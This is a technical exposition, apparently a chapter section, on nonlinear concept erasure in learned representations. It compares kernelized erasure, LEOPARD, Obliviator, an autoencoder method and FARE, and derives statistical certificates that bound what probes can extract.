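### When equal embeddings mean independence

A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never have the same mean embedding. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, point out that the Gaussian kernel is characteristic because its infinitely many features capture statistics of every order. Another way to see this is that the mean embedding, as a function of the point t, is the original distribution blurred by a Gaussian. Blurring weakens fine detail but never removes any of it completely, so in principle one could undo the blur and recover the distribution.

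The kernels x·x′ and (x·x′ + 1)² are not characteristic. In the 90% example, the classes have equal means and variances, so both kernels give an MMD of zero, even though a cubic probe separates the classes perfectly. The Gaussian kernel with γ = ¼ gives an MMD of 1.02 on the same data, out of a maximum of about 1.41.

If the classes have equal mean embeddings under a characteristic kernel, X is independent of Z. Their mutual information is then zero, and no predictor does better than guessing by log loss, accuracy or ranking. This holds even if the certificate covers only kernel probes with a very small norm. For example, Gaussian-kernel probes with a norm of at most 0.001 can extract almost nothing from any representation, but guarding against them exactly still requires removing all information about the concept.

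Exact certificates on a sample are also much rarer for Gaussian kernel probes than for linear probes. LEACE can make the class means of any sample equal, but Gaussian mean embeddings are equal only if both classes contain the same vectors in the same proportions. Two examples of real data almost never have identical representations, so an eraser would have to map examples from different classes onto the same points. Even when two classes come from the same distribution, samples of 500 distinct vectors from each have an MMD of about √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063, if the kernel is so narrow that distinct vectors have almost no similarity. Certificates for Gaussian kernel balls therefore need a tolerance and a limit on the norm. The section "Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family" covers the sampling error.

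### Erasing in feature space and coming back

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended linear erasure to a kernel's feature space. They set up a game between a classifier, trained to predict the concept from the edited features, and a projection, which removes one direction from the features to maximize the classifier's loss. With two classes, the removed direction must be the difference between their mean embeddings.

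A computer can't store an infinite feature list, but Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the removed direction and the classifier's weights can both be weighted sums of the training examples' features, so computing the game's loss requires only kernel values. But computing it once takes on the order of N⁴ operations for N examples, or 10¹² for a thousand, and the problem isn't convex.

They solve both problems with the Nyström approximation, which replaces the N × N table of kernel values with a low-rank table. Each example then has a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the inner products of these vectors approximate the kernel. They relax the resulting linear game on these vectors into a convex problem for the projection. LEACE, which came later, could do this step in closed form. Either way, the guarantee covers only linear probes on these vectors, and the full kernel ball may contain probes that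 use what the approximation left out.

A language model or a downstream classifier takes a vector in the original space as input, but the edited feature vector usually isn't the feature vector of any representation, just as the edited list (x, 5) in the previous section wasn't a number and its square. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a neural network with two hidden layers to turn x into a new vector whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones. A second term in the objective penalises any component that the new vector's features still have in the removed direction.

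The guarantee can be lost here because the network only approximates its target. Suppose that, within each class, the output's features differ from the edited features by a root-mean-square distance of δ. The edited features have equal class averages, and the approximation error can shift each average by at most δ, so the output has an MMD of at most 2δ. For two equally common classes, a probe of norm B could extract up to Bδ/2 nats. With δ = 0.1 and B = 10, this limit is 0.5 nats, most of the information in the label.

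Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before the edit, probes predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy for every kernel. The table shows the accuracy of new probes trained on the edited vectors. The polynomial, Gaussian and linear probes used fixed settings. The results are averages over several settings of the erasing kernel.

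| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | Gaussian probe | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of all kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 58% | 97% |

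The method offered some protection against a probe with the same kernel and settings, though results for the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels varied a lot between runs and settings. Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel brought accuracy back to 98%. The small neural network did equally well whichever kernel the eraser used, so the nonlinear erasers protected against it no better than the linear one.

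Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a single kernel captures everything about gender, and concluded that none of those they tried does. They explained that each kernel defines different features, so removing a concept from one feature space needn't remove it from another. That is correct for edits made in feature space, but if the final word vectors had equal mean embeddings under a Gaussian kernel, no probe of any kind could have recovered gender. The 96% and 97% therefore show that the output vectors were far from meeting this condition. The method had removed one direction from an approximate feature space and then approximated the mapping back to word vectors.

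The edits did little damage. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. In a separate test on BERT representations of biographies, a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.2%.

Kernel spectral removal (kSAL) also applies spectral attribute removal in feature space. It computes its directions directly, so it doesn't require solving a game. Akbari and colleagues group it with kernelized concept erasure and argue that both have a more serious flaw than the approximations.

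### The objection to linear erasure in feature space

Akbari and colleagues object that linear erasure in feature space stops only linear probes on that space. They argue that it gives independence only if the feature map happens to make the representation approximately normal.

The four clusters show how a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept. Under the Gaussian kernel, their four feature vectors are the corners of a three-dimensional shape. Projecting out the difference between the mean embeddings flattens this shape into a square with each class on its own diagonal, which is the original four-cluster pattern again. Linear probes fail on these edited features, but a quadratic probe recovers Z completely.

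Akbari and colleagues instead look for a map whose output is independent of the concept even after an adversary applies another feature map to it. In each round of their eraser, Obliviator, a neural network learns to produce vectors that have a low HSIC with the concept and a high HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. A second step selects features of those vectors that are strongly related to the useful information but have zero covariance with the concept, and passes them to the next round.

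With characteristic kernels, a population HSIC of zero means independence. But training is not guaranteed to reach zero, and a small positive value sets no fixed limit on the information that remains. Akbari and colleagues measure leakage by training several nonlinear probes and reporting the most accurate one. They keep erasing until that accuracy is close to the share of examples in the most common class, so the final accuracy partly reflects the stopping rule, as it does with INLP. The best competing method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above this share on fine-tuned BERT representations of tweets and biographies, and 8 to 12 points above it on representations without fine-tuning.

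### The conjecture that general erasure is intractable

Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that general nonlinear erasure is intractable unless one knows how the data were generated. They base this on a worst case in which the representation contains the concept in encrypted form.

For example, suppose a representation consists of a long random string r and one further bit, which equals Z if a pseudorandom function of r gives 0 and the opposite of Z if it gives 1. Anyone with the function's key can read Z, but without the key no efficient test can tell the two classes apart, so an eraser that learns from labelled examples finds nothing to remove. Someone who knows how the data were generated can delete the bit. Belrose and colleagues likewise note that, for data from a known algorithm, one might break the causal links between the concept and the representation.

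A downstream model without the key can't read the hidden bit either, so the example doesn't rule out certificates against restricted families. It is a problem for claims about every adversary, which researchers make when they aim for full independence.

Akbari and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because they rely on trained probes, and real representations may not hide anything as well as encryption does. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it doesn't specify how much damage is too much.

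### Matching the class distributions directly

LEOPARD, a simpler method by Saillenfest and Lemberger, looks for an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between the class distributions. Its kernel is a sum of five Gaussians whose widths range from one eighth of the average distance between examples to twice that distance. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

This method projects x directly, so it doesn't have to map back from feature space. On the four clusters, keeping only x₁ is an ideal solution because it gives both classes the same distribution and an MMD of zero. But the method uses gradient descent on a non-convex problem, so it may not find the best projection. Eliminating leakage may also require removing many dimensions, since matching whole distributions is stricter than guarding against quadratic probes, which can already require removing half of them.

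Saillenfest and Lemberger found that minimising the MMD could leave strong linear signals behind, since a small MMD doesn't force the means to be equal. They therefore run an orthogonal version of LEACE first and search for the projection in what remains. The class means are then provably equal on the fitting data and stay equal under any later projection, so linear probes are guaranteed to fail on that data. For nonlinear probes, the evidence is again the accuracy of trained networks.

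A projection to 125 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased GloVe words to 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Kernelized concept erasure had left accuracy at 97% on a similar set of words. The result for race in tweets, where guessing also gives 50%, was weaker. Even with 15 dimensions left, a network predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and accuracy on the sentiment task had dropped from 75.8% to 70.2%.

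### Reconstructing everything except the concept

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses an autoencoder. The encoder maps x to a shorter vector, the code, which becomes the edited representation. The decoder is trained to reconstruct x from the code and the concept label. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the HSIC between the code and the concept. Since the decoder is given the label, the code can drop the concept without making the reconstruction worse.

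In the four-cluster example, x₂ is always x₁ times the label. An encoder can keep x₁ and discard x₂, and a decoder that knows the label can restore x₂ exactly. The code is independent of the label and keeps one of the two bits in X, the most any independent code can keep.

The paper proves this optimality for discrete data. It assumes that X is a reversible function of the concept and some other information, U, and that U is independent of the concept. If a code computed from X is independent of Z, then

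I(X; code) = H(X | Z) − H(X | code, Z),

where H is Shannon entropy. Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero, so no other independent code can retain more information about X.

This theorem assumes independence, which is what a certificate would have to establish. It shows that, given independence, exact reconstruction loses none of U. A second result bounds how much of U is lost when reconstruction is imperfect, but it holds whether or not the code leaks the concept, so it doesn't limit the leak. The paper acknowledges that its non-convex training may not reach the ideal conditions.

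The theorem is compatible with the conjecture in *LEACE*, because it describes a perfect eraser without showing how to find one. In the encryption example, an encoder that copied the whole representation would reconstruct it perfectly and have no measurable dependence on Z, so it would satisfy the training objective.

The assumption about U also fails for much real data. In the biographies, some professions have far more women than others, so an eraser can't remove gender completely without losing some information about profession. The paper tests a milder version of this problem on synthetic data by gradually increasing the dependence between the concept and one coordinate of U. A probe for the concept stayed near chance throughout, while the code lost more and more of that coordinate and kept the other two almost intact.

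### What trained probes found

The table shows results for gender in the biographies, using BERT representations without fine-tuning. Always guessing the more common gender gives just under 54% accuracy. FaRM is an earlier nonlinear eraser that spreads out the representations within each class.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
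| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
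| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

The autoencoder keeps far more information about profession than the others at a similar level of measured leakage. But the two sources used different probes, so their rows aren't strictly comparable. The autoencoder paper also reports the run with the best trade-off out of five random seeds for each eraser, so all of its results are somewhat better than those of a typical run.

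The choice of measure can also change which eraser looks best. Saillenfest and Lemberger computed the MDL for gender, where a higher value means that the concept is harder to learn. The MDL was 237 kilobits after FaRM and 194 after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, so FaRM erased more by this measure, although a probe was more accurate after FaRM.

The paper also tried other kinds of probe on the autoencoder. On tweets where the concept was race, inferred from dialect, guessing gives 50.1% accuracy. A four-layer network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbor classifier 57.3%. An audit using only the network would have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbor classifier found.

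The paper also reports a test that doesn't require training a probe. It computes the HSIC between code and concept on held-out tweets, then shuffles the labels 500 times and checks whether the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled values. At the 5% level, independent data should fail about one test in 20. The table shows how many of 20 separate subsamples failed on each of two tweet datasets, with race as the concept in both. Unedited BERT representations failed every time at every size.

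| Dataset | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of other users | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The code is therefore not independent of race, and the results at 1,000 examples show only that the test was too weak to detect the dependence. The dependence is much smaller than before, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on the first dataset and 67 on the second.

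Obliviator, LEOPARD and the autoencoder all reduce the quantity used to certify against a kernel ball. For two equally common classes, the MMD is √(8·HSIC). After allowing for sampling error, B/4 times the MMD limits what any probe in the ball can extract. Because of the square root, the 84-fold fall in HSIC lowers this limit only about ninefold for a given B.

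## Turning a probe's failure on a sample into a bound for the whole family

An exact certificate holds for the distribution used to compute the class statistics, which in practice is a sample. To draw a conclusion about the population, an auditor has to allow for sampling error in a way that holds for every probe in the family, including those nobody trained.

Testing one probe on fresh data can't show that the whole family fails, because even a good estimate of that probe's loss gives only a lower bound on what the family can extract. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on hiding attributes in face-recognition data, notes that this bound is zero for an attacker that performs at chance.

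Write L(f) for a probe's population loss and L̂(f) for its loss on the sample. Suppose that, with high probability, L̂(f) ≤ L(f) + m for every f in V, where m is a margin of error. Then the lowest population loss in the family is at least the lowest sample loss minus m, so

I_V(X → Z) ≤ H(Z) − min L̂(f) + m.

The auditor therefore needs the margin m and the lowest loss that any probe in the family reaches on the sample. "Testing an eraser on new data and checking the computation" explains how to confirm that an optimiser has found this lowest loss.

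### One probe, then a list of probes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin for one probe chosen before anyone sees the sample. If the probe's loss always lies in an interval of width r, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss on n independent examples exceeds its population loss by at most

r · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

A logistic probe whose scores stay between −10 and +10 has a log loss between almost 0 and just over 10, and the width of that range, r, is exactly 10. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.122 nats.

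With M probes on a list, any of them might have an unlucky sample. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact known as the union bound. Allowing each probe a failure probability of δ/M keeps the total below δ and changes the margin to

r · √(ln(M/δ) / 2n).

The margin grows slowly with the number of probes, M, because it depends on M only through a logarithm. In the example, the margin is 0.223 nats for 1,000 probes and 0.290 for a million. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) includes the same kind of term, proportional to √(log M / n), for choosing among M decoders on a new task with limited data.

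Logistic probes form an infinite family, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly. An auditor could cover the family with a grid fine enough that every probe has nearly the same loss as some grid point. In 768 dimensions, however, standard estimates for a grid with a spacing of 0.01 and weights of length at most 10 give about 2,000 to the power 768 grid points. The margin is then 0.54 nats even with a million examples. This is larger than necessary because the calculation counts neighbouring probes as separate chances for a misleading sample, although they succeed and fail on almost the same examples.

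### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures a family's flexibility without counting its members. Let G be the set of functions g(x, z) that give each probe's loss on an example. Draw n examples and, independently, n random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

R_n(G) = E[ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i g(x_i, z_i) ],

where "sup" (supremum) is the highest value that the family reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. The quantity is high if the family usually contains a probe whose losses happen to line up with random signs. A family with one member has complexity zero, because its average product with random signs is zero. If the functions take values of +1 and −1 and can produce every pattern on the sample, the complexity is 1.

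Everything inside the outer expectation depends only on the sample and on signs that a computer can generate. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) therefore estimates the complexity from data and bounds the estimate's error.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe in the family has a sample loss at most

2·R_n(G) + r · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

above its population loss. This is a uniform-convergence bound, since one margin holds for all probes at once. The second term is the same as for a single probe. *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) gives it as the standard consequence of bounded losses, and then shows how to relax boundedness for linear classifiers. That argument uses a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a condition on the data distribution that rules out heavy tails. It suits data with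 a known distribution better than it suits an audit, where an auditor would have to justify the condition.

### The theorem for usable information

Xu and colleagues turned this machinery into an estimate of usable information. They assume that every log-probability a probe can output lies between −C and C. Let Î_V be the usable information computed on the sample, meaning the lowest loss without the input minus the lowest loss with it. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

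| I_V(X → Z) − Î_V(X → Z) | ≤ 4·R_n(G) + 2C · √(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where G is the set of log-probability functions. (Their definition of R_n takes the absolute value of the sum, which can make it somewhat larger.)

The proof bounds Φ, the largest gap between sample loss and population loss over the whole family. Changing one example in the sample changes any probe's average loss by at most 2C/n, so it changes Φ by at most that much. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that changes by a bounded amount when one example changes. It implies that Φ exceeds its expected value by more than C·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ.

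Xu and colleagues bound the expected value by replacing the population with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping an example in the real sample with its counterpart in the imaginary one changes no probabilities, so they can attach a random sign to each difference in loss. The sum then splits into two parts, each of which contributes one Rademacher complexity. They apply this argument twice, to the loss with the input and to the loss without it, which doubles the margin and the failure probability.

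The assumption about C excludes logistic probes with unlimited weights, because such a probe can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If scores are limited to 10 in absolute value, C is just over 10. For total confidence of 95%, δ is 0.025, and the second term alone is 0.054 nats with a million examples and 0.54 nats with ten thousand.

Xu and colleagues work out one linear case in full, but it concerns predicting a vector of numbers instead of a class. The probe outputs a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, whose mean is a linear function of x, so log loss is half the squared error plus a constant. If inputs have length at most k_x, targets have length at most k_y and the weights have a matrix norm of at most 1, the stated bound is

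(M / √(4n)) · (1 + 4·√(2 ln(1/δ))), with M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π.

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by M/√(4n), and the theorem multiplies the complexity by 4, so the 1 in the stated bound should be a 4. With k_x = k_y = 1 and a million examples, this correction raises the margin from 0.035 to 0.043 nats.

### Logistic probes with weights of length at most 10

The same ingredients give a bound for logistic probes. Suppose every representation has length at most 1, the weight vector has length at most B = 10, there is no bias term, and the two classes are equally common. Without a bias, the only constant prediction is one half, which is the best constant when the classes are balanced. Adding the other constant predictors to the family doesn't change the certificate, because none of them beats the trivial loss.

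The calculation takes three steps.

1. For given signs, the sum Σ σ_i (w·x_i) equals w·(Σ σ_i x_i), and its largest value over the family is B times the length of the vector Σ σ_i x_i. That vector is the end point of a random walk with n steps of length at most 1, whose average distance from the start is at most √n. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most B/√n.
2. Log loss in nats never changes by more than the score does. A result known as Talagrand's contraction lemma says that applying such a loss cannot raise the complexity, so the losses also have complexity at most B/√n.
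3. The uniform-convergence margin is 2B/√n + 10·√(ln 20 / 2n).

With a million examples, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.012 nats, for a total of 0.032 nats. With ten thousand examples, each term is ten times as large and the total is 0.32 nats, almost half of the label's entropy of 0.69 nats.

The margin does not depend on the number of coordinates, so a representation of 5,000 numbers gets the same margin as one of 50, as long as its length is at most 1. A data holder can meet this limit by dividing all vectors by a known maximum length or by shortening the few that exceed the limit. The data holder must compute the certificate on the released vectors, because shortening individual vectors after erasure can make the class means unequal again.

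A complete certificate also includes the best gain on the sample and the error in the label entropy. If the best logistic probe has a loss of 0.689 nats on a million examples, its gain over 0.693 is 0.004, and the certificate bounds usable information at 0.036 nats. For a balanced concept, an auditor can use ln 2 for the entropy, because no two-class concept has more. For a 90/10 concept, estimating the entropy from the class frequencies adds an error of about 0.03 nats at ten thousand examples and 0.003 at a million, and the auditor must reserve part of the 5% failure probability for this estimate. The probe would also need a bias, since the best constant score has magnitude 2.2. Allowing biases of magnitude up to 3 multiplies the margin by 1.3.

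### A smaller margin for an upper bound

A certificate needs only an upper bound on usable information, and for that the margin can be smaller. Let f* be the probe with the lowest population loss. Nobody knows which probe it is, but it is the same probe whatever sample the auditor draws. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it as it does to any probe chosen in advance. With probability 95%, its sample loss is at most 0.012 nats above its population loss when n is a million. The lowest sample loss in the family is no higher than the sample loss of f*, so

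I_V(X → Z) ≤ H(Z) − min L̂(f) + r · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The Rademacher term has disappeared. In the example with a best sample loss of 0.689, the certificate improves from 0.036 to 0.016 nats.

The family's flexibility still matters, because a more flexible family reaches a lower loss on the sample. Gaussian-kernel probes without a norm limit can fit the labels of any distinct vectors, so the formula's upper bound on the information they can recover is at least the entropy of the label and therefore rules nothing out.

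Suppose the erasure is perfect and the labels are coin flips independent of X. For the logistic probes, log loss is convex, so the best gain on the sample is at most B times the length of the loss's gradient at zero weights. That length is at most 1/(2√n) on average, so the average gain from chance alone is at most B/(2√n). The table gives this bound in nats for B = 10.

| Examples | Margin that covers every probe at once | Margin for the best probe alone | Average gain from chance, at most |
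|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.322 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.102 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Together, the last two columns give the bound a data holder can expect with a perfect eraser, about 0.17 nats at ten thousand examples and 0.017 at a million. Certifying 0.005 nats, the amount of information in a rule with 55% accuracy, takes about 12 million examples. Limiting the weights to 1 instead of 10 reduces this to about 120,000, because the required sample size grows with the square of the weight limit B.

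The larger margin is still necessary for some purposes. Xu and colleagues bound usable information from both sides, and the lower bound has to allow for a probe that did well on the sample by luck. To bound the loss of a probe chosen after looking at the sample, an auditor also needs a margin that covers the whole family. The argument about f* also fails if someone fitted the eraser on the same sample, because the best probe then depends on the sample.

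### A bound from the class means

An auditor can also measure the gap g between the class means without using probes. We derive the bound here from standard inequalities instead of quoting a published theorem.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two classes. As the proof in *LEACE* shows using Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's expected convex loss is at least what it would be if every example were replaced by its class mean. The scores of the two class means differ by at most Bg. Moving both scores to their average weighted by p₀ and p₁, s̄, therefore changes the class 0 score by at most p₁Bg and the class 1 score by at most p₀Bg.

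If the loss changes by no more than the score does, the move raises the expected loss by at most p₀·p₁Bg + p₁·p₀Bg. After the move the probe is constant, so its loss is at least the trivial loss. The gain over the trivial loss is therefore at most

2 p₀ p₁ B g.

This holds for every convex loss of slope at most 1, including hinge loss, for which it can be exact. For log loss the bound can be halved. Let c be the score of the best constant probe. Log loss is never below its tangent line at c, whose slope is −p₀ for class 1 examples and p₁ for class 0 examples. Averaging over the data gives an expected loss of at least H(Z) − p₀p₁Bg, so

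I_V(X → Z) ≤ p₀ p₁ B g.

When the classes are equally common, this is the Bg/4 bound from "Choosing the probe family, the loss and the tolerance". The probe's bias can be any size, because it shifts both class scores equally.

The auditor can measure only ĝ, the distance between the sample means, so the bound must allow for sampling error. If representations have length at most 1 and each class has n/2 examples, the error in the difference between the two means has average length at most 2/√n. Changing one example moves the difference by at most 4/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the error exceeds this average by more than √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms total 0.0069. With B = 10, a probe's hinge loss is then at most 5ĝ + 0.035 below the trivial loss, and usable information under log loss is at most 2.5ĝ + 0.017 nats.

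The reasoning about f* also improves this bound. The direction of the true gap is the same for every sample, so the auditor needs to allow for error only along that direction. This removes the 2/√n term, and the bound for log loss becomes 2.5ĝ + 0.012 nats. In general, if the auditor knows the class shares, the margin is B·√(2p₀p₁ ln(1/δ)/n). For a 90/10 concept, the margin is 0.007 nats at a million examples.

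An auditor can measure the gap without an optimiser, and one measurement covers every value of B. If the auditor publishes ĝ and the margin, a reader concerned about weights of length 50 instead of 10 can multiply the bound by five.

This bound can be loose because it ignores the spread within each class. Suppose X is +1 or −1, and is +1 for 55% of class 1 and 45% of class 0. The class means are 0.1 and −0.1, so g is 0.2 and the bound for B = 10 is 0.5 nats, but the best logistic probe recovers only 0.005. With a million examples, an auditor who finds the lowest sample loss can certify a bound of about 0.017 nats. The sample loss gives a tighter bound than the gap unless the class means nearly coincide, as they do after an eraser such as LEACE.

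### The same bound for a kernel ball

A kernel probe is linear in the feature list φ(x), so the derivation applies to it with φ(x) in place of x. The gap between class means becomes the MMD, the distance between the classes' mean embeddings. The length of φ(x) is the square root of k(x, x), and it is at most 1 if no kernel value exceeds 1. For the Gaussian kernel it is exactly 1, so nobody has to rescale the representations. For equally common classes, no probe of norm at most 10 extracts more than

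2.5 · (observed MMD) + 0.012 nats

at 95% confidence, if the sample has a million examples. The feature list is infinite, and the bound is the same as for a linear probe on one coordinate.

The bound is almost useless with small samples. For the two samples of 500 vectors in "Kernel probes: equal mean embeddings", which came from the same distribution and had an MMD of about 0.063, the margin is 0.39 nats and the total is 0.54 nats, compared with 0.69 nats in the label. Computing the MMD exactly also requires a kernel value for every pair of examples, or about 500 billion values for a million examples.

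An auditor who wants to try ten kernel widths can certify against all ten by giving each a failure probability of 0.5%. With a million examples and B = 10, this raises the margin from 0.012 to 0.016 nats.

### The limit for accuracy

A certificate about accuracy has to cover thresholds, and limiting the weights no longer helps because multiplying a linear score and its threshold by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged. The standard measure of flexibility for a family of such rules is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) defines it as the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. A line in the plane can split three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways. It can't split any four points in every way, and in the four-cluster example, Z is a labelling it can't produce. For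 linear thresholds on d coordinates, also called halfspaces, the VC dimension is d + 1.

*Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gives a margin due to Vapnik. For error rates and VC dimension h it is

√( [ h·(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ] / n ).

The first part of the numerator comes from the union bound over the labellings that halfspaces can produce on 2n points. The logarithm of the number of these labellings is at most h·(ln(2n/h) + 1). With n = 100,000 and h = 769, halfspaces can produce at most about e^5,045 of the e^138,629 possible labellings.

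For 768 coordinates and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.22 at 100,000 examples and 0.03 at ten million. An older classical form of the bound, with a constant eight times as large under the square root, gives 0.64 and 0.08. Even with the tighter form, if no halfspace exceeded 50% accuracy on a sample of 100,000, the bound would still allow one to reach 72% in the population. The margin is this large partly because the bound makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), Rademacher complexity depends on the data distribution and so allows tighter bounds.

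The argument about f* also works here for an upper bound on accuracy. The most accurate halfspace in the population does not depend on the sample, so the margin of error for its accuracy is only 0.004 at 100,000 examples. But the auditor still needs to know the fewest errors that any halfspace makes on the sample. Finding this minimum is NP-hard in general, and training a classifier gives only an upper limit on it. A program can check every line in two dimensions, but checking every halfspace in 768 dimensions is infeasible.

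A more flexible family of probes can also fit chance patterns in the sample better. Suppose the representations are normally distributed and the labels are coin flips. With 100,000 examples in 768 dimensions, a linear rule fitted to the difference between the class means after whitening gets about 53.5% of the labels right on the sample it was fitted to. The best halfspace gets at least as many right, so even with unlimited computing power an auditor couldn't certify an upper bound on sample accuracy below about 53.5%.

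An auditor can compute a weaker guarantee from the hinge-loss bound. "Choosing the probe family, the loss and the tolerance" gave a limit on how many examples a linear score without a bias can place on the correct side of zero by at least 1 when the class means are equal. If the true gap between the means is at most g, the average hinge loss is at least 1 − Bg/2, so the share of examples that miss this margin is at least (1 − Bg/2)/(B + 1). For B = 4 and a certified gap of 0.007, at most 80.3% of examples can meet the margin, compared with 80% for a gap of zero. The guarantee does not cover scores closer to zero.

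### FARE: restricting the representation

An auditor can instead leave the probes unrestricted and limit the values that the representation can take. *FARE* ("Fairness with Restricted Encoders"; Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) does this for data about people that a producer releases to unknown users. Its encoder sorts every record into one of k cells and releases the same vector for all records in a cell. A yes-or-no classifier must therefore give the same answer for every record in a cell, so there are at most 2^k distinct classifiers, however complicated their code is.

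Jovanović and colleagues certify the parity gap. For any classifier it is at most 2A − 1, where A is the highest balanced accuracy with which anyone could guess the group from the cell. The best guesser names the group to which a cell's records are relatively more likely to belong. With k cells,

A = Σ_i P(cell i) · max( P(group 0 | cell i) / 2P(group 0), P(group 1 | cell i) / 2P(group 1) ).

For example, suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, and group 1 makes up 50%, 60% and 35% of the records in those cells, respectively. The two groups are equally common overall. Then A is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.56, and no classifier has a parity gap above 0.12. A classifier that accepts only the records in the second cell reaches this limit, since it accepts 36% of group 1 and 24% of group 0.

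The producer doesn't know these probabilities and has to bound them from samples. The procedure uses three separate sets of data.

1. On the training set, it computes a confidence interval for the share of each group. This is sound even though the producer used the same data to fit the encoder, because the group shares don't depend on the encoder.
2. On a validation set that played no part in fitting the encoder, it computes an upper limit for the guesser's term in every cell. Each cell gets an equal part of the failure probability.
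3. On a test set, it averages these upper limits over the records and adds a Hoeffding margin, since the sizes of the cells are also estimates.

The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for binomial counts at any sample size. The probability that any step fails is at most 5%. In the three-cell example, with 10,000 records in each set and failure probabilities of 1%, 3% and 1%, the certified gap is about 0.20, while the true gap is 0.12. Adding cells preserves more detail but loosens the certificate, because each interval then uses fewer records.

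Jovanović and colleagues choose the cells by training a decision tree, which divides records by a series of questions about their features. The splitting criterion favors leaves where the task label is nearly uniform and the two groups are mixed, and a parameter sets the balance between these aims. One of the trees for US census data has only six leaves, one of which contains people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree who work in management, business or science. A classifier using this six-leaf representation predicted income with 75.1% accuracy and a measured parity gap of 0.005.

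Jovanović and colleagues trained a small neural network on one representation of health insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute. The network had 79.3% accuracy and a measured parity gap of 26.2%, while the certified maximum gap for any classifier on that representation was 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers of various types on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All their gaps were below 39.1%, but some were clearly larger than the network's, so an audit based only on the network would have underestimated the possible unfairness.

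The best accuracy with FARE was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on unedited data. The loss was larger on tasks not considered in the encoder's training. The table covers five such tasks on the health data, each predicting one group of medical conditions. For each task, Jovanović and colleagues chose the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and the most accurate one with a gap of at most 0.05. The last column gives the best accuracy that any of three earlier methods reached at the 0.20 limit, without a certificate.

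| Task | Certified gap, limit 0.20 | Accuracy, limit 0.20 | Certified gap, limit 0.05 | Accuracy, limit 0.05 | Best earlier method, limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | 0.73 | 79.3% | 0.57 | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| NEU | 0.72 | 73.2% | 0.43 | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| ART | 0.55 | 74.4% | 0.12 | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| MET | 0.48 | 69.8% | 0.12 | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| MSC | 0.48 | 67.4% | 0.12 | 63.0% | 73.0% |

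A certificate of 0.73 is a valid but weak bound, since it allows a balanced accuracy of up to 86.5% in guessing a person's age group. A certificate of 0.12 limits that accuracy to 56%.

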